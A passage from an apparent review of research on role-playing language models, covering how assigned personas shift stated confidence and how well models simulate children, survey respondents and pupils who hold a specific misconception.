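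Small changes in wording can shift the confidence a model reports. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested ten versions of the answer prompt and seven versions of the confidence request, which varied the scale or replaced "confidence" with words such as "certainty". Stated confidence was more stable when the answer prompt changed (0.986 on the study's stability score) than when the confidence request did (0.913). Two studies that ask for confidence in different ways could therefore easily disagree, even with the same roles and models.

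An assigned personality can change the confidence a model reports. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five models judge how relevant documents were to web searches and rate their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 100. The models did this with no assigned personality and with high and low levels of five traits that psychologists commonly use. Models given a highly neurotic role were less overconfident when wrong, but also less confident when right. Models given a highly conscientious role were suitably confident when right but remained overconfident when wrong.

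The judgements in that study also changed. When DeepSeek-v3 played a disagreeable assessor and reasoned step by step, its agreement with human judges on one collection rose from 0.275 to 0.308, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This may reflect stricter standards for relevance more than a difference in knowledge. Roles can therefore affect both confidence and answers, but this does not show that a model can lose access to facts.

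### Changing stated confidence directly

Researchers can change a model's stated confidence without assigning it a role. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), they compared a model's internal activations when it expressed high and low confidence, then pushed the activations along the direction of the difference. Pushing one way raised stated confidence and pushing the other way lowered it, roughly in proportion to the strength of the push. The model was only reporting its confidence, not solving the problem, so the experiment does not show whether the same push would affect its answers. It does show that stated confidence can be controlled through a specific direction in the model's activations, and a role could plausibly act on that direction too.

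Remarks that have nothing to do with knowledge can have a similar effect. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) added approval, criticism or irrelevant remarks to the prompts of three small open-weight models on eight tasks. All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence, and approval raised it most. They also weakened the link between stated confidence and the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Telling the models to make their stated confidence reflect those probabilities did not significantly help.

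If an irrelevant remark can raise a model's confidence, then when a study compares an expert role with no role, some of the expert's extra confidence may come from the added text rather than the expert's reputation. As with accuracy, the fair comparison is between an expert role and an irrelevant one. The lower confidence estimates for laymen are harder to explain this way, because the added remarks raised confidence.

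Little research has tested how assigned roles affect calibration in models released in 2026. Chen and colleagues published their study that year, but they tested models from 2024. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared tasks rather than roles. They found that recent models are still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. Moore and Healy described the same pattern in people.

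In the closest work on the newest models, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to judge a writer's age from a piece of text rather than adopt a role themselves. Several mistook writing style for a sign of who the writer was, and the models that did this most reported 73% to 88% confidence. In five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to whether the judgement was correct or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Adding a sentence about the intended audience helped GPT-5.6 Sol considerably but made no measurable difference to the three weakest models. No one appears to have tested whether adding "You are a layperson" would lower recent models' confidence, their accuracy or both.

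## Simulated young children and simulated crowds

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers compared simulated people with real ones and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Models playing small children made the mistakes real children make, while models playing ordinary adults gave the melting point of aluminium to the exact degree. Those models are long out of date, but newer studies of simulated survey respondents have found similar contrasts.

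### Playing a child of one to six

Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. The researchers wrote the parent's lines in advance, and the model replied to each as the child. Every conversation contained one of two false-belief tasks, which psychologists use to test whether a child understands that other people can believe something untrue.

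In the change-of-location task, a puppet boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes to the playground. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi did not see the chocolate move, but three-year-olds often say the drawer. In the unexpected-content task, the child looks at a candy box, guesses what is inside and then sees that it holds pencils. The parent closes the box and asks what the child's twin sister will think is in it. The right answer is candy, but a child who cannot set aside what he has just learned says pencils.

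Real children improve quickly on such tasks between ages two and a half and five and a half, and most answer correctly by four and a half. Each of the two tasks has one typical wrong answer, which a model playing a three-year-old should often give.

The researchers set up the role in three ways. The plain prompt introduced a conversation between a parent and a child of a given age. In the second version, the model first explained, as an expert in child development, how children's understanding of other minds changes with age, then used this explanation to continue the conversation. The third version began with about 100 utterances from a recorded conversation with a real child and did not include the child's age.

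To score accuracy, Milička and colleagues counted only replies that gave either the right answer or the characteristic wrong one. They analysed replies such as "I don't know" separately, since these may show that the child did not follow the conversation at all. They also measured how complex the child's language was, first by counting letters and then by estimating Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description from which a text can be reconstructed. Nobody can calculate this length exactly, so they used a standard file-compression method, which shrinks repetitive text more than varied text.

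Older simulated children gave more correct answers and used more complex language, though most of the increase in complexity came between the ages of one and two. The simulated six-year-olds answered mostly correctly, so the models had the skill that the younger children were supposed to lack.

The main exception was GPT-4 on the change-of-location task, where it often gave the right answer even when simulating a one-year-old. It was especially over-accurate when the prompt used recorded speech, and it simulated children best when it first wrote out the theory. GPT-3.5-turbo simulated children most faithfully with the other two prompts. With the theory prompt, its accuracy did not follow the expected pattern of development.

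The general rise with age is more reliable than the result for any one age, because each combination of model, task and age has at most 12 conversations with the plain prompt and at most 30 with recorded speech. The researchers compared the models with published findings on child development and did not test any children themselves.

Two replies show that a model can adopt the language of a role without adopting its limits. One simulated one-year-old answered the question about Maxi with "Cup-cup! Choco!", which is a fair imitation of a one-year-old's speech but also the right answer. A simulated two-year-old said "Cupboard!", and the model added a note explaining that a child of this age would not realise that Maxi had missed the move, and would therefore choose the place where the chocolate was last left. The model wrongly gave that place as the cupboard, so it described the child's limitation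 without producing the resulting mistake.

### Younger gamblers and vaguer descriptions

Assigned age also affected how a model gambled. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) had the small open-weight model Vicuna-13B play a two-armed bandit game, a repeated choice between two slot machines with different average payouts. The player has ten turns and sees the result of each. On each turn, the player can try the less familiar machine to find out whether it pays better (exploration) or keep collecting from the one that has paid more so far (exploitation).

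The prompt began with a phrase such as "If you were a 4-year-old", and the model played 2,000 games at each age with each of six wordings. As the assigned age rose from two to 20, the model explored less, exploited more and won more. Its winnings did not change significantly between 20 and 60. Psychologists have reported a similar decline in exploration as children grow up. The researchers measured exploration by how strongly the model favoured the machine it knew less about, so it was probably not just choosing more randomly in the younger roles. But with so many games even a small shift is statistically significant, and no children played the game for comparison.

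Salewski and colleagues also tested expert roles on MMLU. Vicuna did best as an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert in a related subject and worse still as an expert in an unrelated one. The researchers counted the most probable of the four option letters as the model's answer, so refusals could not have lowered the scores. They compared the experts with neutral roles such as "average person", not with a prompt that assigned no role, so their result doesn't contradict that of Zheng, Pei and colleagues, who made that comparison and found no benefit.

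In their last experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT describe 196 kinds of car while playing people of different ages. They removed the car's name from each description and gave the text to a program that matches pictures with words. The program identified about 4% of the cars in photographs from the two-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% from the 20-year-old's, compared with about 0.5% expected from guessing. This comes close to a test of effective ignorance, because it measures how much useful information an answer contains. But a two-year-old's vocabulary would also hide any knowledge of cars that the model was still using.

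### A crowd that knows the exact answer

In 1907 Francis Galton published an analysis of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median guess was nine pounds off, an error of less than 1%, although the middle half of the guesses covered a range of 74 pounds. People now call this effect the wisdom of crowds. It depends on individuals making different errors, which partly cancel out.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tried to reproduce the effect with simulated people. They took five general-knowledge questions from an earlier experiment with 52 human participants and wrote five more. For each question they simulated 1,500 people, who differed only in title and surname. In one prompt, for example, Ms. Huang could not consult any sources and was to make her best guess if unsure. The model then filled in a whole number.

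The table gives the median answer to each of the five original questions, with the width of the middle half of the answers in brackets. The model davinci is the largest version of GPT-3 without post-training, and text-davinci-003 is a later version with post-training.

| Question | Correct answer | Real people | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
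| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100°C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, metres per second | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

On each of the ten questions, most of the people simulated by text-davinci-003 gave exactly the right answer, including 78 for the number of chromosomes a dog has. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave similar results, although almost everyone simulated by GPT-4 rounded the speed of light to 300,000,000 metres per second. Aher and colleagues call this pattern a hyper-accuracy distortion, and hyper-accuracy is now the usual term for simulated people answering more accurately than the real people they represent.

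A slightly less capable model's mistakes help explain the result. Most of its simulated people gave the same wrong answer, that a dog has 38 chromosomes. The model was apparently giving everyone its own best answer, so the crowd was accurate only when the model was.

Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training was responsible. Davinci's answers varied widely, which is consistent with this, but they were not especially realistic. On three of the five questions they varied much more than people's answers did, and the median answer for 100°C in Fahrenheit was 100, the number given in the question. Its answers may have varied because it recalled the facts less reliably, and OpenAI has not published enough about how these models differ to show which explanation is right.

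The researchers found a similar problem when they asked GPT-4 for a story about Alice, a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to get to the moon. Alice overhears her father say that the moon is about 238,900 miles away. Counting on her fingers and toes, she works out that the journey would take 3,982 hours at 60 miles per hour, or 166 days, both correct to the nearest whole number. Overhearing her father is a believable way for Alice to learn the distance, but the story doesn't believably explain how a five-year-old can do long division.

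### Why both findings could be true

The choice of models can't fully explain the conflict, because both experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The results may differ because documented errors are easier to imitate than ignorance of a fact. Books on child development describe what three-year-olds say about Maxi. A model that has learned this pattern can predict both that the child will fail and which wrong answer the child will give.

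Ms. Huang's guess at how many bones she has isn't in any book, so to simulate her, the model would have to make up a plausible wrong number, and then a different one for the next person. But the right number appears throughout its training data, and post-training rewards the model for giving it.

Neither study tested this explanation, but the question about Mars offers a little support. The median human answer was 365, presumably because many people gave the length of a year on Earth. Two of the earlier GPT models gave medians of 365 and 366. This wrong answer has an obvious source, so a model could reproduce it without inventing a number. But these models may have failed to recall the right figure.

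However, documentation alone is not enough to make a model reproduce an error. The story of Maxi is one of the best-known tests in developmental psychology, yet GPT-4 often answered it correctly when playing a one-year-old. Perhaps documentation makes imitation possible, while post-training makes the model more likely to give the correct answer anyway.

The prompts could also explain the difference. A child's age implies a limit on what the child understands, but a title and surname give almost no information about what an adult knows. If adding "left school at 14" made the simulated crowd's answers as varied as those of real people, we would have less need to explain the difference by documented errors. Alice's arithmetic is evidence from only one story, but it suggests that stating an age is not always enough.

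A better test would use two sets of questions that real people find equally hard. On one set, most people who are wrong would give the same well-known wrong answer, and on the other, their wrong answers would vary widely. If models imitated both kinds of error equally well, or equally badly, the explanation would be wrong. It would also be less plausible if simulated children failed just as realistically on tasks unlike any in the published literature.

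Aher and colleagues came closer to that second test with garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but often mislead the reader, such as "While the lecturer taught the students who were bored and hungry left the class." The largest model in this experiment simulated people who judged such sentences ungrammatical more often than the same sentences with a clarifying comma. The effect also appeared with 24 sentences the researchers wrote themselves, so it is not limited to examples the model may have read. But the sentences may have misled the model itself, in which case it was not imitating anyone. Simulating pupils with an assigned misconception avoids part of this uncertainty, because the prompt can describe the error.

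### Factual knowledge in newer simulated respondents

Since 2025, much of this research has used digital twins. A model receives a real person's answers to earlier questions and then answers new ones as that person. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of 2,058 Americans who had each answered about 500 questions over roughly two and a half hours.

One of their tests concerned anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The real participants showed this effect. But when asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, so their answers could show almost no anchoring. The twins did show the effect when estimating the height of a redwood tree. The question about African countries is a textbook example of anchoring, so this result fits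 poorly with the idea that documented errors are easy to imitate. Whether the model has an exact figure for the answer may matter more.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with people from the same group and twins based on GPT-4.1. In the studies that included factual questions, the twins "tended to display perfect knowledge", even though the prompt included each person's answers to 85 questions on cognitive ability, including tests of numeracy and financial literacy. The model apparently made little use of this evidence of what the person got wrong. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the twins' overall performance.

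The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), which concerns attitudes and behaviour more than facts, reports the same problem.

One of the 19 studies, on default effects, bears directly on documented errors. A default effect is people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. Peng and colleagues used the exact wording of a famous 2003 experiment on organ donation and a green energy scenario in which they had changed the company names. Real participants showed a clear default effect for green energy but no detectable one for organ donation. The twins showed the opposite pattern. When donation was the default, 88% of the twins were donors, compared with 61% of the real people.

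The twins seem to have reproduced the published result instead of predicting what their human counterparts would do. This supports the view that models imitate documented behaviour more easily, but it also shows that the imitation can be wrong. The evidence is only one pair of scenarios, though, and both came from published studies, so they differ only in how well known they are. Default effects also concern what people choose rather than what they know.

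*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) offers a different reason why some errors persist. Its digital twins usually behaved more rationally than people, but they were more likely to keep biases that follow from what is typical in language. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller because the fuller description seems to suit her. A model could make this mistake because the words fit together well, without imitating a known human error. The paper also suggests that post-training may suppress other intuitive mistakes.

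The clearest recent evidence on factual errors comes from a compound-interest question in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), which used the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B to simulate people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. The question was how much a savings account holding €2,000 would contain after two years at 10% interest. The correct answer is €2,420. When the model had only seven facts about each person, such as age, income and education, nearly all the simulated respondents got this right.

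The researchers used total variation distance to measure how far the simulated answers were from the real ones. This is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match, and here it was 0.58. If almost every simulated respondent chose the right answer, this implies that only about 42% of the real people did.

Giving the model about 175 of each person's other survey answers reduced the distance to 0.37. Some simulated respondents now made the common mistake of applying simple interest, which gives €2,400. But the simulated respondents still got the question right too often, and Garzón and colleagues found that they did not reproduce people's "don't know" replies or more unusual errors. This is roughly what one would expect if models can imitate a familiar mistake more easily than a lack of knowledge. A conventional statistical model came closer to the real answers,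 with a distance of 0.23, but it had learned from other people's answers to the same question, including the wrong ones. The language model had not been shown those answers.

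## Simulated pupils who are supposed to hold a misconception

When Garzón and colleagues asked simulated Europeans about compound interest, the model had to predict which mistake each person would make. Designers of simulated pupils can avoid this problem by describing the mistake in the prompt. The model then has one wrong rule to follow, so anyone can work out how the pupil should answer. But the model has to keep following that rule while a teacher asks questions, gives hints and raises objections.

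### Why the pupil has to stay wrong

Trainee teachers need practice in working out why a pupil is wrong, but real classrooms offer it unpredictably. According to *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026), a trainee may see a particular difficulty with fractions once and never again under similar conditions. A simulated pupil can have the same difficulty for every trainee, as long as the difficulty doesn't disappear after a vague remark.

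Research on AI tutors has the same problem. Some developers train tutors by reinforcement learning in conversation with simulated pupils, because training on that scale with real children is impractical, as Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*. Rewarding a tutor whenever the pupil reaches the right answer does little to improve its explanations if the pupil would have got there without them.

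In a third use, real students learn by teaching a simulated novice. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, warn that if the novice is too competent, the students may stop explaining and accept its answers.

### A pupil who cannot borrow

Raphael, one of the simulated pupils that Xu and colleagues studied, is a third-grader who has never understood borrowing (regrouping). In each column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. For 325 − 74 he works out 5 − 4 = 1 and 7 − 2 = 5, brings down the 3 and gets 351 instead of 251.

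His profile also lists what he can do. He knows subtraction facts up to 20 by heart, so he gets 18 − 9 right. He understands place value and can carry in addition, but he can't use addition to check a subtraction. If a teacher gives him directions, he follows them on the current problem but goes back to his own method on the next. This makes him more stubborn than many real children, but the exercise is meant to train teachers to draw out his thinking, not to teach him borrowing.

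Suppose the teacher asks how many apples Raphael would have left if she took 30 of his 325. His method gives 315. In one session the model leaked the correct answer, 295. In another, after a hint from the teacher, Raphael said he thought his mistake was subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time. A pupil who could explain that would have little need of the lesson. The model can also make Raphael weaker than his misconception implies. Asked to take 70 from 120, he once said he didn't know, although his method gives 150.

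### Leaks in conversations with teachers

Xu and colleagues examined 130 transcripts of human teachers talking to Raphael or one of two other simulated pupils. One was a first-grader who adds by drawing circles and counting on, and the other was a fifth-grader who identifies a mystery powder by testing every property, even the uninformative ones. Human annotators had marked 488 departures from the assigned profiles in the pupils' 3,339 utterances.

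Knowledge leakage made up 66.9% of these violations in subtraction, 55.4% in science and 36.5% in addition. Too much insight into the pupil's own thinking accounted for 12.4%, 10.7% and 7.7%, respectively. More than half of the violations in the addition exercise were of other kinds, such as failing to show a skill the pupil is supposed to have. GPT-4o played the first-grader and GPT-5.3-chat played the other two pupils, so the differences between exercises may come from the model, the task or both.

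The researchers picked all 130 transcripts because each contained at least one violation, so these figures do not show how often simulated pupils leak. Even the overall rate, about one utterance in seven, is probably higher than a teacher would see in ordinary use.

To find out what causes the leaks, Xu and colleagues revisited cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had leaked in subtraction or science. They gave several models the teacher's last question again, three times under each of four conditions. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile again.

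| What came before the teacher's question | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, copied into the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with the model writing the pupil's side afresh | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Single-question tests therefore seem to overstate how reliable a simulated pupil will be in a lesson. But part of the rise probably comes from how the researchers chose the cases. Each of these conversations had already led GPT-5.3-chat into a lapse, so replaying one restores whatever helped to cause it. In the new conversations, which make a fairer comparison, the rise is only about eight points in subtraction and 12 in science. The samples may also be small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases.

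Other studies also give reason to expect a role to weaken as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several, including one from 2024 in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. One suggested cause is that the system prompt influences replies less as the conversation after it gets longer. The subtraction transcripts averaged nearly 38 turns, which is long enough for drift to occur. However, a teacher who talks for longer also asks more leading questions, and Xu and colleagues did not vary length and pressure separately.

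More capable models generally leaked less often, though the comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5.3-chat because it used only cases where that model had already failed. The researchers also ran GPT-5.5 with no reasoning and with high reasoning effort. High effort slightly reduced leaks on single questions but slightly increased them in all three conditions with a conversation. Longer reasoning may give the model more chances to notice that the pupil's sum is wrong, as o1 did when its weak pupil kept catching his own slips. But the difference deserves little weight, because four language models judged the replies, and people accepted only 81% of the roughly 200 verdicts they reviewed from those on which at least three models agreed.

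### Giving up at any sign of correction

A simulated pupil who never changes his mind would be easy to build but not much use to a tutor. He needs to change it for the right reason. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested whether simulated pupils do this. They gave seven open-weight models a maths problem together with a pupil's wrong answer and told them to reply as that pupil. For example, a pupil who can't borrow would get 63 for 182 − 125 instead of 57.

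The teacher then responded in one of three ways. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer. Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception from the same area of maths. Generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. A faithful pupil should move to the right answer much more often after the first than after the other two. Do and colleagues measure this with a selective flip score:

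SFS = *F*<sub>T</sub> − ½(*F*<sub>M</sub> + *F*<sub>G</sub>)

Each *F* is the share of pupils who switch to the correct answer after targeted (T), misaligned (M) or generic (G) feedback. If 80% switched after targeted feedback, 20% after misaligned feedback and 10% after generic feedback, the score would be 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. A score near zero means the content of the feedback made no difference. The table gives results for four of the models on one of the two sets of problems.

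| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either set, even when the prompt encouraged it to consider whether the feedback was relevant to its reasoning. Models that were better at solving the problems unaided tended to score lower. The researchers describe this as sycophantic, meaning that the models go along with whatever the user seems to want. But the pupils usually explained the correction rather than just giving in, sometimes with an idea that the teacher had not mentioned. In one case, Qwen3 80B Thinking received misaligned feedback and corrected itself on the ground that absolute values cannot be negative. Only the targeted feedback made that point,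 so the model had evidently solved the problem again for itself.

Some models abandoned the misconception even after working out what it was. The researchers never told the models which misconception to hold, but in a further test they asked each model to explain the wrong answer before it received any feedback. Several of the stronger models gave a coherent explanation that fitted the intended misconception, then dropped it once the teacher objected.

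A more serious gap is that no real pupils took the same test. A child who hears "that's not right, try again" will sometimes find a careless slip, so the ideal correction rate after generic feedback is above zero. But a child who has never learned to borrow is very unlikely to correct himself nine times out of ten after being told only that he was wrong.

Tests on real dialogues gave similar results. Scarlatos and colleagues had models write each of the pupil's turns in 382 online chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils. Where the real pupil had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt made the same one 2.2% of the time, and the reasoning model GPT-5 mini did so 0.9% of the time. The prompted models mostly answered correctly instead of making other mistakes, so these low figures don't only reflect the difficulty of predicting a child's exact mistake. Giving GPT-4.1 a summary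 of the whole dialogue, including the pupil's errors, raised its match rate to only 18.7%.

### Following a stated misconception once

Newer models do far better at a simpler version of the task. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin and Bauer, 2026) asked 13 models to predict the output of short Python programs as a beginner with a particular misconception would. One program creates an empty list, then checks whether the list has any elements and whether its first element is 1. Python skips the second check because the first fails, so the program prints "safe". A beginner who thinks Python always evaluates both checks will expect an error, because an empty list has no first element.

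The prompt described the misconception, and each of the 30 misconceptions had two questions, one multiple-choice with four options and one true-or-false. Claude Opus 5 gave the beginner's answer to 96.7% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.0%. The lowest rate among the six Anthropic and OpenAI models was 85.0%. All six could also answer every question correctly when asked to, so they weren't giving the beginner's answers for lack of knowledge.

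Some models specially trained on computer code followed the misconception less often than their ordinary counterparts. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 followed it on 86.7% of questions, but the coding version of the same size did so on only 45.0% and gave the correct answer on 53.3%. The coding model's written reasoning began from the misconception, then switched midway to solving the problem. Yeltekin and Bauer attribute this to its training on large amounts of correct code. That is plausible, but the smaller pairs of models support it only weakly. The coding model followed the misconception slightly less often than its ordinary counterpart at 14 billion parameters (55.0% against 61.7%), but more often at seven billion (53.4% against 38.3%).

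The true-or-false questions also make the task easier, because the beginner's answer is the wrong one and a model can work out the truth and say the opposite without simulating a beginner. This shortcut is not enough for the four-option questions, but the published results combine the two types.

Without a list of answers, models can find it hard to apply even a stated misconception. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) tested three large open-weight models on 101 misconceptions. In one example, the models were told that a pupil thinks √(*a*² + *b*²) equals *a* + *b*, and had to give the pupil's value for √(*x*² + 4) when *x* is 3, which is 3 + 2 = 5. Across all the misconceptions, they gave the expected wrong answer 47.5% of the time. When solving problems themselves, they were correct 68.5% of the time, so some of the failures may be ordinary mathematical mistakes.

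Apartsin and colleagues tried to remove whole skills, such as fractions, while leaving others in place. Their prompt listed the skills that the pupil had and lacked, told the model to make consistent mistakes on the missing ones, and gave examples. With both rules and examples, Claude's simulated pupils kept their other skills nearly intact. On the missing skills, they scored 7.6% of Claude's normal level in fourth-grade maths and 16.2% in fifth-grade maths. Rules alone or examples alone worked much less well.

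This shows that a prompt can control which questions the pupil gets wrong. It is weaker evidence that the pupil lacks the skill, because these scores are well below chance for four-option questions. Claude must have recognised and avoided many of the right answers, as with the simulated toddler who scores 3% on a graduate exam. Particular misconceptions might have led it to the wrong options, but the researchers had specified only missing skills.

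### A rule applied once and a belief held under questioning

Opus 5's success is compatible with the failures that Do and colleagues found, because the tasks differed. Yeltekin and Bauer stated the rule, asked one question and did not object to the answer, whereas Do and colleagues left the rule unstated and then objected to the answer. The models also differed. Yeltekin and Bauer included the leading models of 2026, while Do and colleagues tested only open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters.

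The choice of models is unlikely to explain everything, because both studies tested Qwen3 models. The ordinary 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 followed a stated misconception 86.7% of the time. The three Qwen3 models that Do and colleagues tested, one smaller and two larger, switched to the correct answer at least 92% of the time when told only that the pupil was wrong.

A model can apply a stated rule once by following an instruction. To hold a belief under questioning, it has to respond to each remark as the pupil would understand it. If a teacher says, "Look at the tens column again," Raphael sees 2 and 3, subtracts 2 from 3 and finds nothing wrong, but the model detects that he should have borrowed. Post-training has also rewarded the model for accepting valid corrections, and a teacher's corrections are usually valid. The scripted parent who talked to the simulated children aged one to six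 could not press them in this way.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues come closest to combining the two tasks, because Raphael's profile states his rule and real teachers questioned him about it. The model still leaked in many of the selected cases, even when it received the question on its own. Stating the rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, but because of how the researchers selected the cases, we can't tell how often a current model would fail.

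None of these studies spells out a misconception in the prompt and then measures how often a leading model abandons it after a correction that should not change the pupil's mind. A test could give the model Raphael's rule, ask it to answer 182 − 125 as Raphael, and then supply the three kinds of feedback that Do and colleagues used. A new subtraction problem that needs borrowing would show whether the model still followed his rule.

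### Training the mistake in

If prompts are too weak, developers can train the model. Do and colleagues trained two small models on thousands of invented replies in which pupils changed their answer only after targeted feedback. On one set of problems, the selective flip score rose by 0.555 for Qwen3 4B and by 0.447 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the other set, where the misconceptions were harder to tell apart, the gains were 0.250 and 0.090. Models trained on one set also improved on the other. The training taught the models when a pupil should change his mind, but it presumably did not remove their own knowledge of the method, since they still had to reach the correct answer after targeted feedback.

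Another approach is to train the misconception into the model. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on worked algebra problems that contained one characteristic error, such as expanding 3(*x* + 2) as *x* + 6 by multiplying only the second term. The models learned the error but also got worse at problems where it should not arise. Adding correct solutions to the training data, sometimes as few as one for every four wrong ones, largely fixed this.

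Models trained only on final answers reproduced the misconception less than 30% of the time, however many examples they saw, apparently because a wrong answer does not show where the pupil went wrong. This is a practical obstacle because schools often record pupils' answers without their working.

Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, address the data shortage by having a model generate examples. The model proposes a wrong answer, such as 17 for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, and a misconception that might explain it, such as taking the range to be the largest number. It then solves the problem as a pupil with that misconception. If the result is 17 again, the example counts for more in training. The method improved the simulation of wrong answers on teacher-written questions by at most 9%. *StudentSim* (2026) instead bases each simulated pupil's mistakes on a real learner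 by training on that learner's records, which must be detailed.

### Taking the knowledge out

Machine unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Song and colleagues applied it to Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, using 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python. They chose 16 common topics for the model to forget. For each question in the forgetting set, they replaced the correct answer with three plausible wrong ones and trained the model on those. At the same time, they trained it on other questions to preserve the rest of its knowledge.

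The original model got about 85% of the test questions right. Accuracy fell to about 75% when the researchers used a tenth of the questions on the chosen topics for unlearning, and below 50% when they used four tenths or more. Developers can therefore roughly set the novice's level by choosing how much the model unlearns. But if all the questions had four options, like the one the paper prints, a score just under 50% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

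Further training also improved the novice. In one version, the researchers retrained it on the correct answers. In another, they used a second language model as a coach, which generated explanations of the novice's mistakes over several rounds and supplied the text for further training. Both methods recovered part of the lost accuracy, and coaching usually recovered more. Before coaching, the novice's output described a certain Python command as hiding an error message for security. Afterwards, it correctly described the command as linking a new error to the original one.

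This helps a trainee or student tutor because the novice's improvement depends on the teaching, which may not be true of a prompted pupil. But the novice isn't a pupil like Raphael, because the training pushes the model towards several wrong answers on each question, so its mistakes need not follow from any single rule. It is also unclear whether unlearning works better than a good prompt. The paper's abstract reports more novice-like responses than from models that were only prompted, but its limitations section leaves the comparison with prompting to future work. All the results come from one small model and one subject.

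### Whether a model can "unknow"

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that prompting cannot make a broadly capable model "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert habits still shape its reasoning when it plays a beginner. They call this the competence paradox. In their view, a valid simulated pupil must apply his misconception wherever it is relevant, make mistakes that follow from what he knows and does not know, and perform at his normal level everywhere else.

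Some evidence supports the first part of the argument. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) trained models to withhold a fact whenever the prompt told them to forget it. It then examined the models' layers, the successive stages of their computation, and found that the models were on course to give the answer until the last layer, where they switched to saying that they had forgotten. The paper concluded that the models "pretend to forget".

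A model that retains the knowledge may still be able to simulate someone who lacks it. The people who pretended not to know the solution in Battleship fooled other players even though they still knew it. Opus 5 certainly knew how Python treats an empty list when it gave the beginner's answer. Retained knowledge can leak, but how often it does depends on the model, its training and what the teacher says.

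A trainee teacher needs the simulated pupil to behave as described, whatever the model itself can do. A model that can borrow correctly would suit her well if it kept to Raphael's method until she explained borrowing properly. It does need to be able to subtract, since Raphael is supposed to know that 18 − 9 is 9 and to get 325 − 74 wrong in one specific way.

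## Dead historical figures asked about later events

The designers of a simulated pupil like Raphael have to spell out what he does not know. For a historical figure, the date of death sets most of those limits, because nobody knows what happened after their own death. In *Concept Incongruence*, Xiaoyan Bai and three colleagues at the University of Chicago tested whether language models respect that limit when they play someone who has died. The title refers to requests whose parts clash, such as drawing a unicorn with two horns. Asking a model playing Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, about the politics of 1990 is a milder clash, because the model can answer but has to decide what she is supposed to know.

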